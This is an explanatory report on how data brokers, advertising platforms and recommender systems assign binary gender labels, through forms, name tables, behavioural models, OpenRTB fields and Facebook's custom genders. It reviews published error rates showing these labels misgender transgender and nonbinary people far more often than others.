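# Binary gender labels in data brokering, advertising and recommender systems, and their effects on transgender and nonbinary people

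## What are gender labels in advertising and recommendation, and whom do they misdescribe?

A gender label is a value that a company stores with a person's account, contact details or web browser to mark that person as male or female. Data brokers sell these labels, and advertising platforms use them to choose who sees an ad. Recommender systems, the software that ranks songs, products or posts for each user, sometimes use them to guess what a person will like. A label may be declared, meaning the person picked it on a form, or inferred, meaning software guessed it from other data, such as a name or browsing history. Either way, there are usually two values, though some platforms add "unknown" for users they have not classified.

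Binary gender labels, male or female, describe most people correctly but misdescribe many transgender and nonbinary people. Even a correct label can mislead a company about what someone wants.

### Terms and numbers

Sex recorded at birth is the entry, normally male or female, on a person's first birth record. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or some other gender, while gender expression is how a person presents gender outwardly, through clothing, voice, name or behaviour. A transgender (or trans) person has a gender identity that differs from the sex recorded at birth, so a trans woman is a woman who was recorded as male at birth. A cisgender person's gender identity matches the sex recorded at birth. Nonbinary people have a gender identity that is not simply man or woman, and some, but not all, also call themselves trans. Misgendering means treating or labelling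 a person as a gender that is not theirs, and both people and software do it.

A database column headed "gender" can hold sex recorded at birth, gender identity or gender expression. A value copied from an old public record may be the sex recorded at birth. A sign-up form collects something closer to identity, as far as its options allow, and a camera picks up only expression. The same person can therefore get different labels from different evidence. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, give the example of Alex, a cisgender woman whom people might take for a man from her name and for a woman from her appearance. Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Much Ado About Gender*, reviewed research on search engines and recommender systems and found that computer scientists used identity and expression almost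 interchangeably.

The main estimates of the transgender population of the United States come from the Williams Institute, a research centre at the UCLA School of Law. In *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?*, Herman and Flores (2025) estimate that 2.8 million people aged 13 and over identify as transgender, or 1.0% of that age group, including about 2.1 million adults (0.8%) and 724,000 people aged 13 to 17 (3.3%). Among adults, 2.7% of those aged 18 to 24 identify as transgender, compared with 0.3% of those aged 65 and over.

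The polling company Gallup gets a slightly higher figure for adults. Its *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 13,000 adults during 2025. Of those adults, 9% identified as LGBTQ+, and 12% of that group identified as transgender, or about 1.1% of all adults. The year before, Gallup reported 1.3%. The two organisations ask the question differently, and 5% of Gallup's respondents gave no answer, so a range of roughly 0.8% to 1.3% is a reasonable estimate.

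Nonbinary people are harder to count. About a third of the transgender adults in the Williams estimate, some 707,000 people, are nonbinary, but Herman and Flores had to infer that number from survey answers. Interviewers asked whether people considered themselves transgender. Those who said yes chose between "male-to-female", "female-to-male" and "gender nonconforming", and Herman and Flores treated the last answer as nonbinary. This method misses nonbinary people who do not also identify as transgender, and may include a few people who meant only that they dress or behave unconventionally. Better numbers may be slow to come, because federal data collections have lost more than 360 questions on sexual orientation and gender identity since January 2025, according to the Williams Institute's *Impact Report 2026* (2026).

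Average accuracy can easily hide errors about groups this small. A system that mislabelled every transgender adult in the United States, and nobody else, would still label 99.2% of US adults correctly.

### Three kinds of system

A data broker collects and sells data about people it has no direct relationship with. California requires data brokers to register, and about 570 had registered according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026). *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) describes how brokers combine public records, phone locations and tracking across websites and apps into profiles that contain both recorded facts and guesses. Marketers buy most of this data, but lenders, insurers and investigators also buy it for purposes such as fraud detection and identity checks, so errors can spread well beyond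 advertising.

Gender is routinely sold in at least one part of the data trade, the market for "leads", meaning the contact details of possible customers. For *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026), researchers bought back their own leads. Every platform they studied sold gender, alongside name, phone number, date of birth, income, height and weight, and none checked who was buying. The data sold did not always match what people had typed into the forms, which led the researchers to suspect that one seller was filling gaps with other brokers' data or with placeholder values.

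It is less clear how many brokers hold a gender field. California now requires brokers to declare each year whether they collected data on gender identity and gender expression, according to *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, lists the entries of 33 brokers that had reported sharing data with companies or governments in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Eight of the 33 list gender identity. This is weak evidence about the industry, because the 33 are an unusual group, the entries are self-reported, and seven of the companies later told EPIC that theirs contained mistakes. The true share with a plain male/female column is probably higher, since a broker could easily decide that such a column is not "gender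 identity".

Advertising platforms such as Google's and Meta's use gender in ad targeting, where the advertiser chooses who may see an ad, and in reports to advertisers on who responded. Gender also affects ad delivery, the platform's automated choice of which eligible users see the ad. The software predicts who will find an ad relevant, and those predictions can differ by gender even when the advertiser targets everyone. In the United States, platforms do not let advertisers target housing, credit or job ads by gender, but that rule does not cover delivery.

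Google's gender label has three values: male, female and unknown. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) point out that advertisers can select users labeled male or female but have no direct way to select those labeled unknown. The unknown label mostly reflects a lack of data rather than a third gender, since many people use search engines without logging in. But Corpus and Koenecke note that people with nonbinary identities, like people who leave little trace online, are more likely to be labeled unknown.

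Recommender systems have used gender since the beginning. Grundy, one of the earliest, recorded the user's gender and based its first suggestions on gender stereotypes, which the user could correct in conversation. Gender gives a system something to base recommendations on when a new user has no history. Of the 73 papers in Pinney and colleagues' review that had a gender variable, 21 used it to personalise results and another 20 used it to audit a system, for instance to check whether it served men and women equally well. Gender labels can also describe the people who made the items. Spotify used artists' gender to check how often its recommendations led listeners to women's music.

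### How a label travels

Gender labels reach advertisers and recommender systems by several routes. A website sells its traffic data to a broker, which assigns a gender to each browser and groups the browsers into an "audience segment", such as women aged 25 to 34. An advertiser buys the segment, and an automated buying service finds those browsers on other sites and shows them the ad. Advertisers can also use a platform's own labels, which come from users' settings or from guesses based on their browsing. A shop or streaming service can buy a gender attribute for its own customers and feed it to its recommender. At each handover, the buyer gets little or no information about the label's source, including whether the person entered it or a program guessed it. A person who wants to correct a mistake has to find out which company made it, often one they have never heard of.

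### Three faults that are easy to confuse

Sometimes the company has picked the wrong one of its two labels. For example, a trans woman changed her name and online profiles years ago, but a broker's file still lists her as male, so a clothing chain that bought the file sends her a menswear catalogue. This is the simplest form of misgendering, and switching her to the other label would correct it. Cisgender people also get the wrong label, and some brokers make such errors often (earlier audits that Corpus and Koenecke cite found those brokers' labels less accurate than a coin flip).

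A nonbinary person has a different problem when a shopping app requires them to choose male or female to open an account. Neither label is correct, so improving accuracy cannot help, and neither does asking people directly. Pinney and colleagues argue that self-declaration is the most ethical way to collect gender data, but that it still leads to misgendering when the form has only two options. Adding an "other" option helps only partly, because it groups together people with quite different genders.

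A correct label can still tell a company little about what a customer wants. Pinney and colleagues describe a system that the fast-food chain KFC and the Chinese technology company Baidu offered in 300 Beijing restaurants. A camera scanned the customer's face, software guessed their gender, age and "beauty", and a screen suggested a meal. In Baidu's own illustration, a man in his early twenties would get a chicken burger, wings and a cola, and a woman in her fifties would get porridge and soybean milk. Even if the software guesses the woman's gender and age correctly, she may want chicken. Cisgender people often encounter this kind of error.

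The faults can occur together or separately, and a wrong label occasionally helps someone. A trans man whom a platform labels female may see an ad for cervical screening that he needs, and correcting his label to male could hide it from him. So a company that measures only how often its labels match people's gender learns nothing about people whose gender isn't among the options, and very little about whether its ads are useful.

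Dong and Wang similarly divide objections to predicting gender into objections to assigning someone a gender, to the gendered norms that predictions reinforce, and to the set of labels itself. They go further in arguing that a guess can wrong a person even when it is correct, because people have special authority over what their own gender is, and a company that infers it bypasses them. Someone who sees the label as a harmless marketing estimate will not be persuaded, and the disagreement is largely about whether a hidden guess counts as a claim about the person at all.

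### Why sellers want the label

Gender is among the attributes advertisers ask for most. The figures people usually quote come from a May 2018 survey of 300 US marketers by Lotame, which runs a platform for managing audience data. Age ranked first among demographic attributes at 76% and gender second at 61%, ahead of household income at 50%. Neumann and Tucker, in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, present these numbers as what firms buy. Marketing Dive, a trade publication that covered the survey when it came out, describes them more loosely as a ranking of demographics. According to Demand Gen Report (2018), 42% of marketers actually bought data on gender and age, compared with 34% who bought geographical data.

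The Lotame survey is old, and the company had an interest in the market it described. Statista's *Types of third-party data in digital advertising campaigns in North America* summarises a 2023 survey of people who plan and buy automated ad campaigns, in which 78% used demographic data from third parties, 89% used data on behaviour and 89% used data on interests or intent. The two surveys asked different things, and "demographic" in the 2023 survey covers more than gender. Still, demographics seem to have become one input among several while remaining very common.

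Only 20% of the buyers in the 2018 survey were very confident that the data they bought was accurate, but inaccurate labels can still be profitable. Suppose that 5 in every 100 people would click on an ad for handbags, but 7 in every 100 people with a female label would. An advertiser who pays for each view gains by using the label if it costs less than the extra clicks are worth, even though 93 of every 100 people who see the ad would not click on it. The label has to be right only somewhat more often than chance, and nobody in the transaction needs to know whom it misdescribes. Platforms infer gender because advertisers value fine-grained targeting and want to know who is responding, and Corpus and Koenecke say the practice continues because it is profitable.

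The case for using gender is weaker in recommender systems, which usually learn a person's tastes from what that person does. Pinney and colleagues advise against personalising by gender altogether, citing an old maxim that recommenders should "box products, not people". They found no paper that argued convincingly for the practice; researchers assumed it was sensible or did it because others had.

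Some organizations use gender labels for purposes other than selling. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that wanted its ads for small-business assistance to reach women and men equally. Using Google's gender labels, the agency found that its ads had gone disproportionately to users Google had labelled male.

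## How do data brokers and advertising platforms decide that someone is male or female?

Companies base gender labels on evidence ranging from a form the person filled in to the gender of the person's contacts. They seldom publish their exact rules, so outsiders rely mostly on help pages, academic work on similar software and a few tests of the platforms.

### Forms and records

A form gives the most direct evidence, but the stored value can still differ from the person's choice because the database may have fewer options than the form. Google asks people for their gender when they create an account. The question is optional and has more than two answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads demographics*, a guide for advertisers. Advertisers get only Female, Male and Unknown, so Google needs a rule for converting other answers into these three categories. It might put everyone who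 gave another answer in Unknown, along with people who are logged out, or it might ignore the answer and guess.

Twitter, now X, guessed the gender of users who had not entered one. In May 2017 it began showing people the data it held on them for advertising, and some found a gender they had never given. Rutherford-Morrison reported in *Twitter Is Guessing People's Genders For Ad Targeting* that users could change it to male or female or type in something else, but only after Twitter had made its guess. X still guesses users' gender. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) quotes its current explanation that the gender comes from "your profile and activity".

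Gender labels also come from existing records. Voter files in several US states have a column for sex or gender, and so do many customer lists. Software matches a record to a person by name, address, date of birth or email, then copies the entry. If the file is out of date, the copy can keep a marker that a trans person has since changed.

Data brokers often mix records with guesses. For example, Experian, a credit bureau and data broker, combines state licensing records with a predictive model to build a segment of people in certain occupations. Skydeo, which resells audience data, lists the segment as "Deterministic/Modeled", so a buyer cannot tell which people came from a licence and which came from the model. A gender segment built the same way would have the same problem.

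### First names

When a list has names but no gender column, a company can look each name up in a table. The US Social Security Administration, for example, publishes how many babies received each first name every year, split by the sex on the birth record. If F is the number of girls registered with a name and M the number of boys, the estimate is

p = F / (F + M)

The company then sets a threshold. At 0.9, the software writes "F" if p is at least 0.9 and "M" if p is at most 0.1. It leaves everyone in between blank or passes them to another method. Year of birth helps, since some names have moved from boys to girls over the decades. Country also matters because a name's usual gender can vary between cultures, as with Nicola (Flesch and Burnett, 2025, *Characterizing Non-binary French*).

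In a hypothetical case, Kit is nonbinary and has used that name for six years, but their supermarket loyalty card still has their old first name. The card's application form didn't ask for gender. The supermarket sells its customer list to a broker, whose table has 10,000 births under the old name, 9,900 of them registered female. The resulting estimate of 0.99 is above the threshold of 0.9, so the software labels Kit "F". The broker sells the list to a clothing retailer and puts Kit's email address in an audience segment called "women 25–34". A second broker buys the segment and merges it, by email address, into a profile of Kit that previously had no gender.

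The broker never used Kit's gender identity. It used an old name, two birth counts, a threshold and an email address, which would have produced the same "F" if Kit were a man or a woman. A bigger table would not help, because it would still count births. The 0.99 may be a good estimate of what Kit's birth certificate says, but the broker is wrong to file it under "gender".

Merging profiles can also make the guess look stronger than it is. Suppose a third company buys Kit's profile from both brokers and treats the two "F" entries as independent evidence. It would multiply the odds of 99 to 1 from each and get 9,801 to 1, or a probability of about 0.9999. But both entries came from the same name lookup, so the odds are still 99 to 1.

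If the supermarket changes the name on Kit's card at Kit's request, its next list will be right. But both brokers, the retailer and the third company already have the "F" in their files, and nothing in the sale requires the supermarket to tell them about the change. Even if Kit finds the first broker and persuades it to delete the label, the label can return the next time that broker buys data from someone who copied it.

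Skydeo, a reseller, offers its Experian occupation segment on The Trade Desk (a service that buys ads automatically), Google, Yahoo, TikTok, Facebook and television services such as Roku and Hulu. It estimates that the segment reaches about 42.5 million devices on average. A correction at Experian would have to pass through Skydeo and then each of those services before it changed the ads that a person sees.

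### Browsing, writing, pictures and contacts

Without a declared gender, a record or a useful name, companies turn to behaviour. The usual approach starts with users who have declared themselves male or female. A program learns which signals, such as regular visits to a particular site, are more common in each group. A simple version gives each signal a weight w, which is positive if the signal is more common among women and negative if it is more common among men. For a new user it adds the weights up:

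s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here each x is 1 if the user shows the signal and 0 otherwise, and b is a starting value that depends on how many women the training group contains. The sum becomes a probability through p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). With b = 0 and two signals weighted 1.5 and 1.0, s is 2.5 and p is about 0.92, which passes a threshold of 0.9. Commercial models are more complicated and use far more signals, but they also produce a probability. Google's *About demographic targeting* accordingly describes reaching people who are "likely to be" of a given gender. Its example is a women-only fitness studio that wants to avoid showing its ads to men.

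A model like this divides all the probability between male and female, so it cannot return "nonbinary". A score near 0.5 means only that the signals are weak or point both ways. It doesn't show that someone is neither a man nor a woman, since a cisgender man with mixed interests can score 0.5 and a nonbinary person can score 0.95.

Programs can infer gender from text in a similar way, using words and phrases as signals. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues give the example of a program that associates "mechanic" with men and "secretary" with women because its training data does. They also list the posts a user likes, the search results they open and the time they spend on particular threads as possible signals on X. They could not check which of these X uses because its code for inferring gender is not public.

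In some languages, grammar gives stronger evidence of a writer's gender than word choice does. In written French, a man who writes "I went" normally puts *je suis allé* and a woman *je suis allée*. A program can search for *je suis* and check the ending of the word that follows. Flesch and Burnett cite a 2013 study by Ciot and colleagues in which this rule outperformed conventional machine learning on French text. To see how the rule would classify nonbinary people, Flesch and Burnett collected 18,662 texts from 398 accounts on Reddit, Twitter and three French forums, all by users who had explicitly called themselves nonbinary.

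Some of the writers used forms made to avoid the masculine and feminine, some switched between the two, and some consistently used one. A program that equates feminine endings with women would label many in the last group as women, although each had publicly said otherwise. Adding a rule for nonbinary forms would not fix this. Flesch and Burnett found that the full stop some writers put inside a word, as in *français.e*, was largely confined to one platform, and concluded that a system based on it would misgender people.

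Software can also estimate gender from faces in profile photos or in images from cameras in public places. *Audience Targeting in DOOH*, a guide from Trillboards, which sells advertising on public screens (digital out-of-home, or DOOH), describes a record for each person the camera detects. The record includes the person's estimated age range, gender and dominant emotion, how long they stayed and how long they looked at the screen. Passers-by have no account where they can see or change the guess.

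Finally, some programs infer a user's gender from the gender of their contacts, assuming that people mix mostly with their own gender. A simple version labels a person female if the share of their contacts whom the company has labelled female is above a threshold. Wrong labels among the contacts can therefore make the guess about the user wrong, and the user's label in turn affects the guesses about their contacts.

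LinkedIn infers gender from profile information, including the pronouns that other members use when they recommend someone, according to *Gender Gaps in Online Social Connectivity, Promotion and Relocation Reports on LinkedIn* (Kalhor, Gardner and colleagues, 2024). It also used first names but not photos, according to help text that a member of the forum Mumsnet pasted into the thread *LinkedIn Show your pronouns on your profile* (2021), though this second-hand copy may be out of date. If LinkedIn still infers gender this way, it could use a 2015 recommendation in which a manager praised "his" work to infer that a trans woman is male. To prevent this, she would have to hide the recommendation or ask for a new one. LinkedIn's privacy policy still mentioned inferences about gender in May 2026, when maevo quoted it in *Many different types of personal data are collected* (2026), on a site where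 volunteers review terms of service.

All of these programs need examples of people labeled by gender, and those labels are often guesses too. Twitter gave researchers no structured data on its users' gender, so annotators guessed it from profile pictures and, in some datasets, user names and descriptions. Flesch and Burnett describe this as a gender inference task in itself, and ask how an annotator could know from a photo that someone is not nonbinary. Such datasets label nonbinary people as men or women before any training starts, and the program's accuracy then measures how well it agrees with the annotators.

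### What the advertising standards allow

Labels then have to pass between companies in a common format. When someone opens a page with space for an ad, an ad exchange (an automated marketplace) sends a message called a bid request to possible buyers, whose software replies with prices within a fraction of a second. Most of the industry formats these messages using OpenRTB, a standard from the trade body IAB Tech Lab.

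OpenRTB has a gender field with three values: "M", "F" and "O", where "O" means the person is known to be something other than male or female. If the sender does not know the person's gender, it leaves the field out. This design is better than Google's menu in one respect, because it separates "other" from "unknown". But version 2.6 of the standard deprecated the field, along with year of birth, so both remain for the sake of older software but companies are supposed to stop relying on them.

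BidMachine, an ad exchange, still listed a gender field in its documentation in June 2026, with "O" as the example value. The *User Object* pages of The MediaGrid and TripleLift also listed one, in March 2026 and April 2025 respectively. Documentation often lags behind software, and BidMachine was moving its documentation to a new site. These pages are therefore decent evidence that some exchanges accept the field, but very weak evidence of how often anyone fills it in.

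Even without the gender field, a bid request can convey gender through audience segments. Companies used to name these segments as they liked, but IAB's *Audience Taxonomy* gives them shared names and numbers. Version 1.1 has about 1,500 segments, according to Trillboards, and four of them are for gender: Female, Male, Other Gender and Unknown Gender. A publisher can attach the number for "Female" to a reader and send it in the bid request with a code that identifies the taxonomy.

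*How to use the IAB Audience Taxonomy*, a guide from the news-site software company Arc XP, explains how a publisher can store the taxonomy's numbers for each reader in a form that other systems can use. Google Ad Manager, a tool for selling ad space, lets publishers match their own segments to the taxonomy. Google shares the categories with buyers, subject to privacy constraints.

OpenRTB has fields for the data provider and for the segment's number, name and value. It has no dedicated field for whether the gender was declared or inferred, though companies may add their own. For user IDs, however, a recent addition to OpenRTB lets the company passing on the ID state how it was matched to the person and who did the matching. This lets buyers judge how reliable each ID is, according to Experian's *New OpenRTB specs ensure identity resolution can be done transparently*. A buyer may therefore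 learn how a company linked Kit's phone to Kit's laptop without learning how Kit came to be labeled "F".

### What the platforms offer

Most platforms offer advertisers fewer gender options than OpenRTB or the IAB taxonomy. The table shows how five of them determine a user's gender and which options advertisers can choose. The options listed for Facebook, TikTok and X are as of 2025, and LinkedIn's are as of 2021.

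| Platform | Where the gender comes from | What an advertiser can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | The user's choice; a custom gender comes with a pronoun | Men, women or everyone |
| Google | An optional account setting with more than two answers; otherwise a guess from activity | Female, Male, Unknown |
| LinkedIn | A guess from the profile | Female, Male |
| TikTok | A guess from the data TikTok holds | Male, female or everyone |
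| X | The user's own entry, in free text if they wish (2017); otherwise a guess from profile and activity | Men, women or everyone |

Display & Video 360, Google's service for large advertisers, also accepts male, female and unknown, according to Google, as does the simplified product described in Google's *Demographic targeting in Smart campaigns*. Microsoft's search advertising has only male and female. An older Yahoo tool, described in Yahoo's *Age & Gender Filters*, had a third choice, "All (female and male)". A publisher could send "Other Gender" in a bid request, but none of these tools has a matching option.

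Advertisers can also adjust their bids by gender, for instance offering 20% more to show an ad to people labelled female. According to Google, Microsoft applies no adjustment to people whose gender it does not know. Google advises advertisers to exclude the Unknown group only if they are sure they want a smaller audience. Google's menus list Unknown as an ordinary option, whereas Corpus and Koenecke write that advertisers cannot target those users directly. The two descriptions may differ only in wording, if in practice advertisers mostly choose whether to keep or drop the group.

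A platform that does not ask users their gender may still label them male or female. Bivens and Haimson (2016), in *Baking Gender Into Social Media Design*, went through the ten most popular English-language social media platforms as a new user opening an account and as a new advertiser creating an ad. Twitter and LinkedIn had no gender field for users, but both have inferred gender for advertising, as the table shows. When a form leaves out gender, people don't have to choose between two wrong answers, but they also don't see the label unless they look for it.

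Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found that users of X's desktop site had to go through four menus and then enter their password to see their inferred gender, and that the mobile app had no visible way to see it. LinkedIn has a "Use your gender for ads" switch, which is listed with the inferred data in the advertising settings, according to Guideflow's *How to turn off using gender data for ads on LinkedIn*. Neither setting affects copies held by other companies.

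### Facebook's custom genders

Facebook is the best-documented case of a platform that offers users many genders but uses two for business. Communication researcher Rena Bivens traced ten years of its design and summarised the results in *Programming violence under a progressive surface* (2016). When Facebook started in 2004, gender was an optional field on the profile page, with male and female as the only choices. Because people could skip it, the database stored 1 for female, 2 for male and 0 for undefined. Facebook later added gender to the sign-up page and made it compulsory, still with two choices.

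In February 2014 Facebook added a "custom" setting to profiles with 56 more options, including agender, genderqueer and nonbinary. A year later it let people type in their own term, at least in US English. New members still had to pick male or female to open an account, and could use the longer list only afterwards. Bivens points out that this requirement put nonbinary people in breach of Facebook's terms, which banned false personal information.

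Bivens queried Facebook's database with the Graph API Explorer, a tool that Facebook provided for software developers. Anyone who chose a custom gender also had to choose "he", "she" or "they" as a pronoun, and the stored gender depended on that pronoun. The query returned female for a user who chose "gender questioning" and "she", and no gender for a user who chose "they".

Bivens argues that the reason was commercial, since advertisers wanted data in two categories about "real" people, and Facebook's 2012 prospectus for investors had emphasized its users' authentic identities. Her evidence on storage is strong because she tested it directly, but her evidence on motive is more circumstantial. A two-value column can also survive because changing it is expensive. New America's *When Binary Code Won't Accommodate Nonbinary People* compares this to same-sex marriage in the United States, which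 forced a redesign of databases that allowed marriages only between a man and a woman. Whatever the reason, Facebook offered people 56 new gender options with no sign that advertisers would still see them as male or female.

Facebook's sign-up page has since added a custom gender option, which still includes a choice of pronoun. Bivens's test is more than ten years old, and Meta, Facebook's owner, may store the answer differently today. If it doesn't, the pronoun determines which ads a nonbinary person can get, so someone who picks "she" is eligible for ads aimed at women, and someone who picks "they" gets only ads open to everyone.

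### When the advertiser does not set gender

Platforms increasingly encourage advertisers to let software choose their audience. In Google's Performance Max campaigns, the advertiser supplies a budget, a goal, images and text, and Google decides where the ads run and who sees them. Search Engine Land describes the option to exclude age groups in Performance Max as new, and notes that Google's Shopping campaigns allow no demographic targeting. Meta has moved in the same direction with Advantage+, which can treat an advertiser's choice of gender as a suggestion and may also show the ad to people outside that group.

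When advertisers don't target by gender, someone with the wrong label faces one less obstacle. If a menswear shop targets men, Kit's "F" label keeps Kit from seeing the ad, no matter how many jackets Kit has looked at. If the shop leaves gender open, the software takes those jackets into account when it estimates how likely Kit is to click.

It does not make delivery neutral, however. Corpus and Koenecke cite an experiment by Ali and colleagues in which more than 80% of the people who saw bodybuilding ads on Facebook were men. Software that learns from past clicks can produce a result like that without any gender column, since men and women click on different things on average. If many advertisers pay extra to reach women, a campaign with a small budget also tends to reach more men, even when the advertiser wants both. Other advertisers' use of gender labels thus affects who sees ads from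 campaigns that do not use them. When cosmetics companies bid up the price of reaching everyone marked "F", a low bid for an ad that Kit might like is more likely to lose.

Platforms also use gender for purposes other than targeting. Meta needs it for its Variance Reduction System, which it introduced after the US housing department sued it over ad delivery that favoured users by race or gender. For housing, job and credit ads, the system adjusts delivery so that the age, gender and race mix of the people who see an ad comes close to that of the people eligible to see it. Meta therefore needs a gender for its users even in categories where advertisers cannot target by gender. Other advertisers can opt in to the system, though Corpus and Koenecke report that doing so raises their costs significantly and gives them little extra control.

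## How often are the labels wrong, and for whom?

Error rates for gender labels range from under 5% to well over 50%, depending on the method and the people being labeled. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found that X had the wrong gender for about 6% of cisgender users who had not declared one, and for 40% of users whom they classed as non-cisgender. Older tests found that data brokers mislabeled the general public much more often, while an older test of Google found its labels fairly accurate. The published results of those older tests have no category for transgender or nonbinary people, so they can't be used to estimate error rates for the users whom a two-label system is most likely to mislabel.

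### Errors on X

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recruited X users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and surveyed them in November 2023. The paper reports 1,553 valid responses in its methods section but 1,523 in its abstract. Respondents were 31 on average, and nearly nine in ten came from Europe or Africa. Each gave their gender identity, sex, sexual orientation and gender expression, and said whether they had entered a gender when they joined the platform. They then logged in, looked up the gender on their account and reported whether it was right.

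X had the wrong gender for 72 (10%) of the roughly 723 people who did not report entering a gender. The error rates cover only this group, which makes sense because a label that someone typed in doesn't show how well X guesses.

| Respondents who had not declared a gender | Number | Wrong label | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 355 | 25 | 7% |
| Female | 367 | 47 | 13% |
| Straight | 457 | 24 | 5% |
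| Not straight | 265 | 48 | 18% |
| Cisgender | 637 | 38 | 6% |
| Non-cisgender | 86 | 34 | 40% |

One number in the table, the 38 errors for the cisgender group, differs from the published figure. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues print 52, but they also report 599 correct labels out of 637, which leaves 38 errors. The 52 is probably a copying mistake, because it is also the number of correct labels in the non-cisgender group. With 38, the errors add up to 72, the same total as in the comparisons by sex and by sexual orientation. Using 38 also gives the chi-squared value they report for this comparison (91.52), but using 52 does not.

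The 40% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 86 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%, and even the low end is roughly five times the cisgender rate.

It is less clear who the 86 people are. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues sorted people into "cisgender" and "non-cisgender" by gender expression, not identity. A cisgender woman who dresses androgynously could therefore count as non-cisgender, and a trans woman with a feminine style could count as cisgender. In the whole survey, only 0.7% of respondents (about 11 people) gave their gender identity as transgender and 3.1% (about 48) as nonbinary. The researchers report no separate error rate for trans women or trans men.

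The published counts allow a rough estimate of the error rate for people who identify outside the two categories. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues compared male and female respondents twice, leaving these people out the second time. The number of respondents fell from 722 to 680 and the number of errors from 72 to 39, so 33 of the 42 people left out had the wrong label, an error rate of 79%. Software that guesses only male or female would be expected to mislabel all 42. The other nine may have found the label close enough, or entered a gender years ago and forgotten it. They may also include trans people who chose "transgender" on the survey and whom X had correctly labelled as men or women.

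Without those 42 people, X mislabelled 8% of female and 4% of male respondents. That gap is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run several tests at once. The evidence that X mislabels women more often than men is therefore much weaker than the evidence about gender-nonconforming users.

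Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues tested whether differences in age or habits alone explained the 40% by fitting a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds that a label is right. They adjusted for age, continent, time spent on X and the topics people used it for. The coefficient for non-cisgender expression was −2.27, which means the odds of a correct label fall to about a tenth (e^(−2.27) ≈ 0.10).

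The raw counts give nearly the same result. Cisgender respondents had 599 right labels and 38 wrong ones, or odds of about 16 to 1 that a label was right. Non-cisgender respondents had 52 right labels and 34 wrong ones, or odds of about 1.5 to 1. Age, continent and habits therefore seem to explain very little of the difference.

Gay and bisexual users may have had more wrong labels than straight users because X has trouble mostly with unconventional gender expression, which is more common among gay and bisexual people. When orientation was considered alone, not being straight had a coefficient of −1.29, meaning the odds of a correct label were just over a quarter of those for straight users. When Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues put sex, orientation and expression into one model, the coefficient for orientation shrank to −0.48, too small to distinguish from zero, while the one for expression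 stayed at −2.00. With only 72 errors, though, the model cannot separate the effects of overlapping traits very well.

The survey has other weaknesses. Respondents checked their own labels, and nobody verified that they had read the right screen. People who sign up for paid surveys may differ from other X users, and X may have changed its software since 2023. *Gendering algorithms in social media* (Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher error rate of nearly 20% in an earlier survey of 109 Twitter users. Twitter had mislabelled 8% of the straight men, 16% of the straight women and 25% of the gay men. The sample is too small for the individual percentages to mean much, but the pattern is similar to that in the larger survey. A 2026 companion article analyses the larger survey's November 2023 responses, so it is not an independent measurement.

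### What users thought of the guesses

The X survey also asked all respondents, including those who had declared a gender, "Should Twitter assume your gender?" They answered on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and about three-quarters of those who took a side disagreed. The second question was how they felt about being unable to remove gender from their account. Respondents answered in their own words, and three researchers sorted the answers into seven levels from very negative to very positive. Nearly four in five of the non-neutral answers were negative. The researchers did not calculate how often they agreed with one another, so small differences on this scale deserve little weight.

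Respondents with a wrong label were less favourable both to Twitter assuming gender and to the inability to remove it. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found that mislabelled respondents' odds of giving a more favourable answer were 37% lower than other respondents' on the first question (odds ratio 0.63) and 68% lower on the second (odds ratio 0.32).

The 0.63 is less certain than the published table suggests. Its coefficient (−0.47) and standard error (0.22) imply a p-value of about 0.03, ten times the published value, which probably has a misplaced zero. The 0.32 is much more certain.

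Neither result proves that the wrong label caused the hostility. The models adjusted for sex and sexual orientation but not for gender identity or expression. Nonbinary people may well object to X guessing anyone's gender, whatever X guessed about them, and they were also far more likely to have a wrong label, so this overlap probably explains some of the association. Women were also more critical of gender inference than men (odds ratio 0.53), and people who were not straight were more critical than straight people of having no way to remove the label (0.59).

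In their comments, many respondents complained about privacy, and many were surprised to learn that X guessed their gender at all. One person whom X had labelled male suspected that posts about research and politics were the reason, and called this sexist. People with correct labels mostly said they were fine with the practice.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also treat the comments as evidence that misgendering causes harm. This is their weakest inference, because several of the comments they quote come from people who say they don't mind the labels but imagine a trans person would. Interviews with trans and nonbinary people are better evidence on that point.

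### Names

The X survey tested a finished product, so it cannot show which input to the guess caused the errors. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) reports a much larger test of first names. The researchers surveyed scholars who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals from 2015 to 2020, and received usable answers from 19,924 of them. They then ran the scholars' names through four programs, including genderize.io, the most popular, and compared the results with the scholars' own answers.

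Genderize.io was wrong for 4.6% of the scholars in the sample. It misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and did especially badly with Chinese names, mislabeling 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It was wrong for 57% of transgender scholars and, because it has only two labels, for every nonbinary scholar. Nonbinary people made up less than 1% of the sample but accounted for about a sixth of the errors.

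The 57% error rate for transgender scholars mostly reflects nonbinary people who also call themselves trans. The sample included 97 transgender scholars, so about 55 were mislabeled. Lockhart and colleagues report that 92% of those 55, or about 51, were also nonbinary. That leaves four or five errors among the other 46 or so trans scholars, most of whom were presumably trans women and trans men. Their error rate was therefore around 10%, higher than the overall 4.6% but far below 57%.

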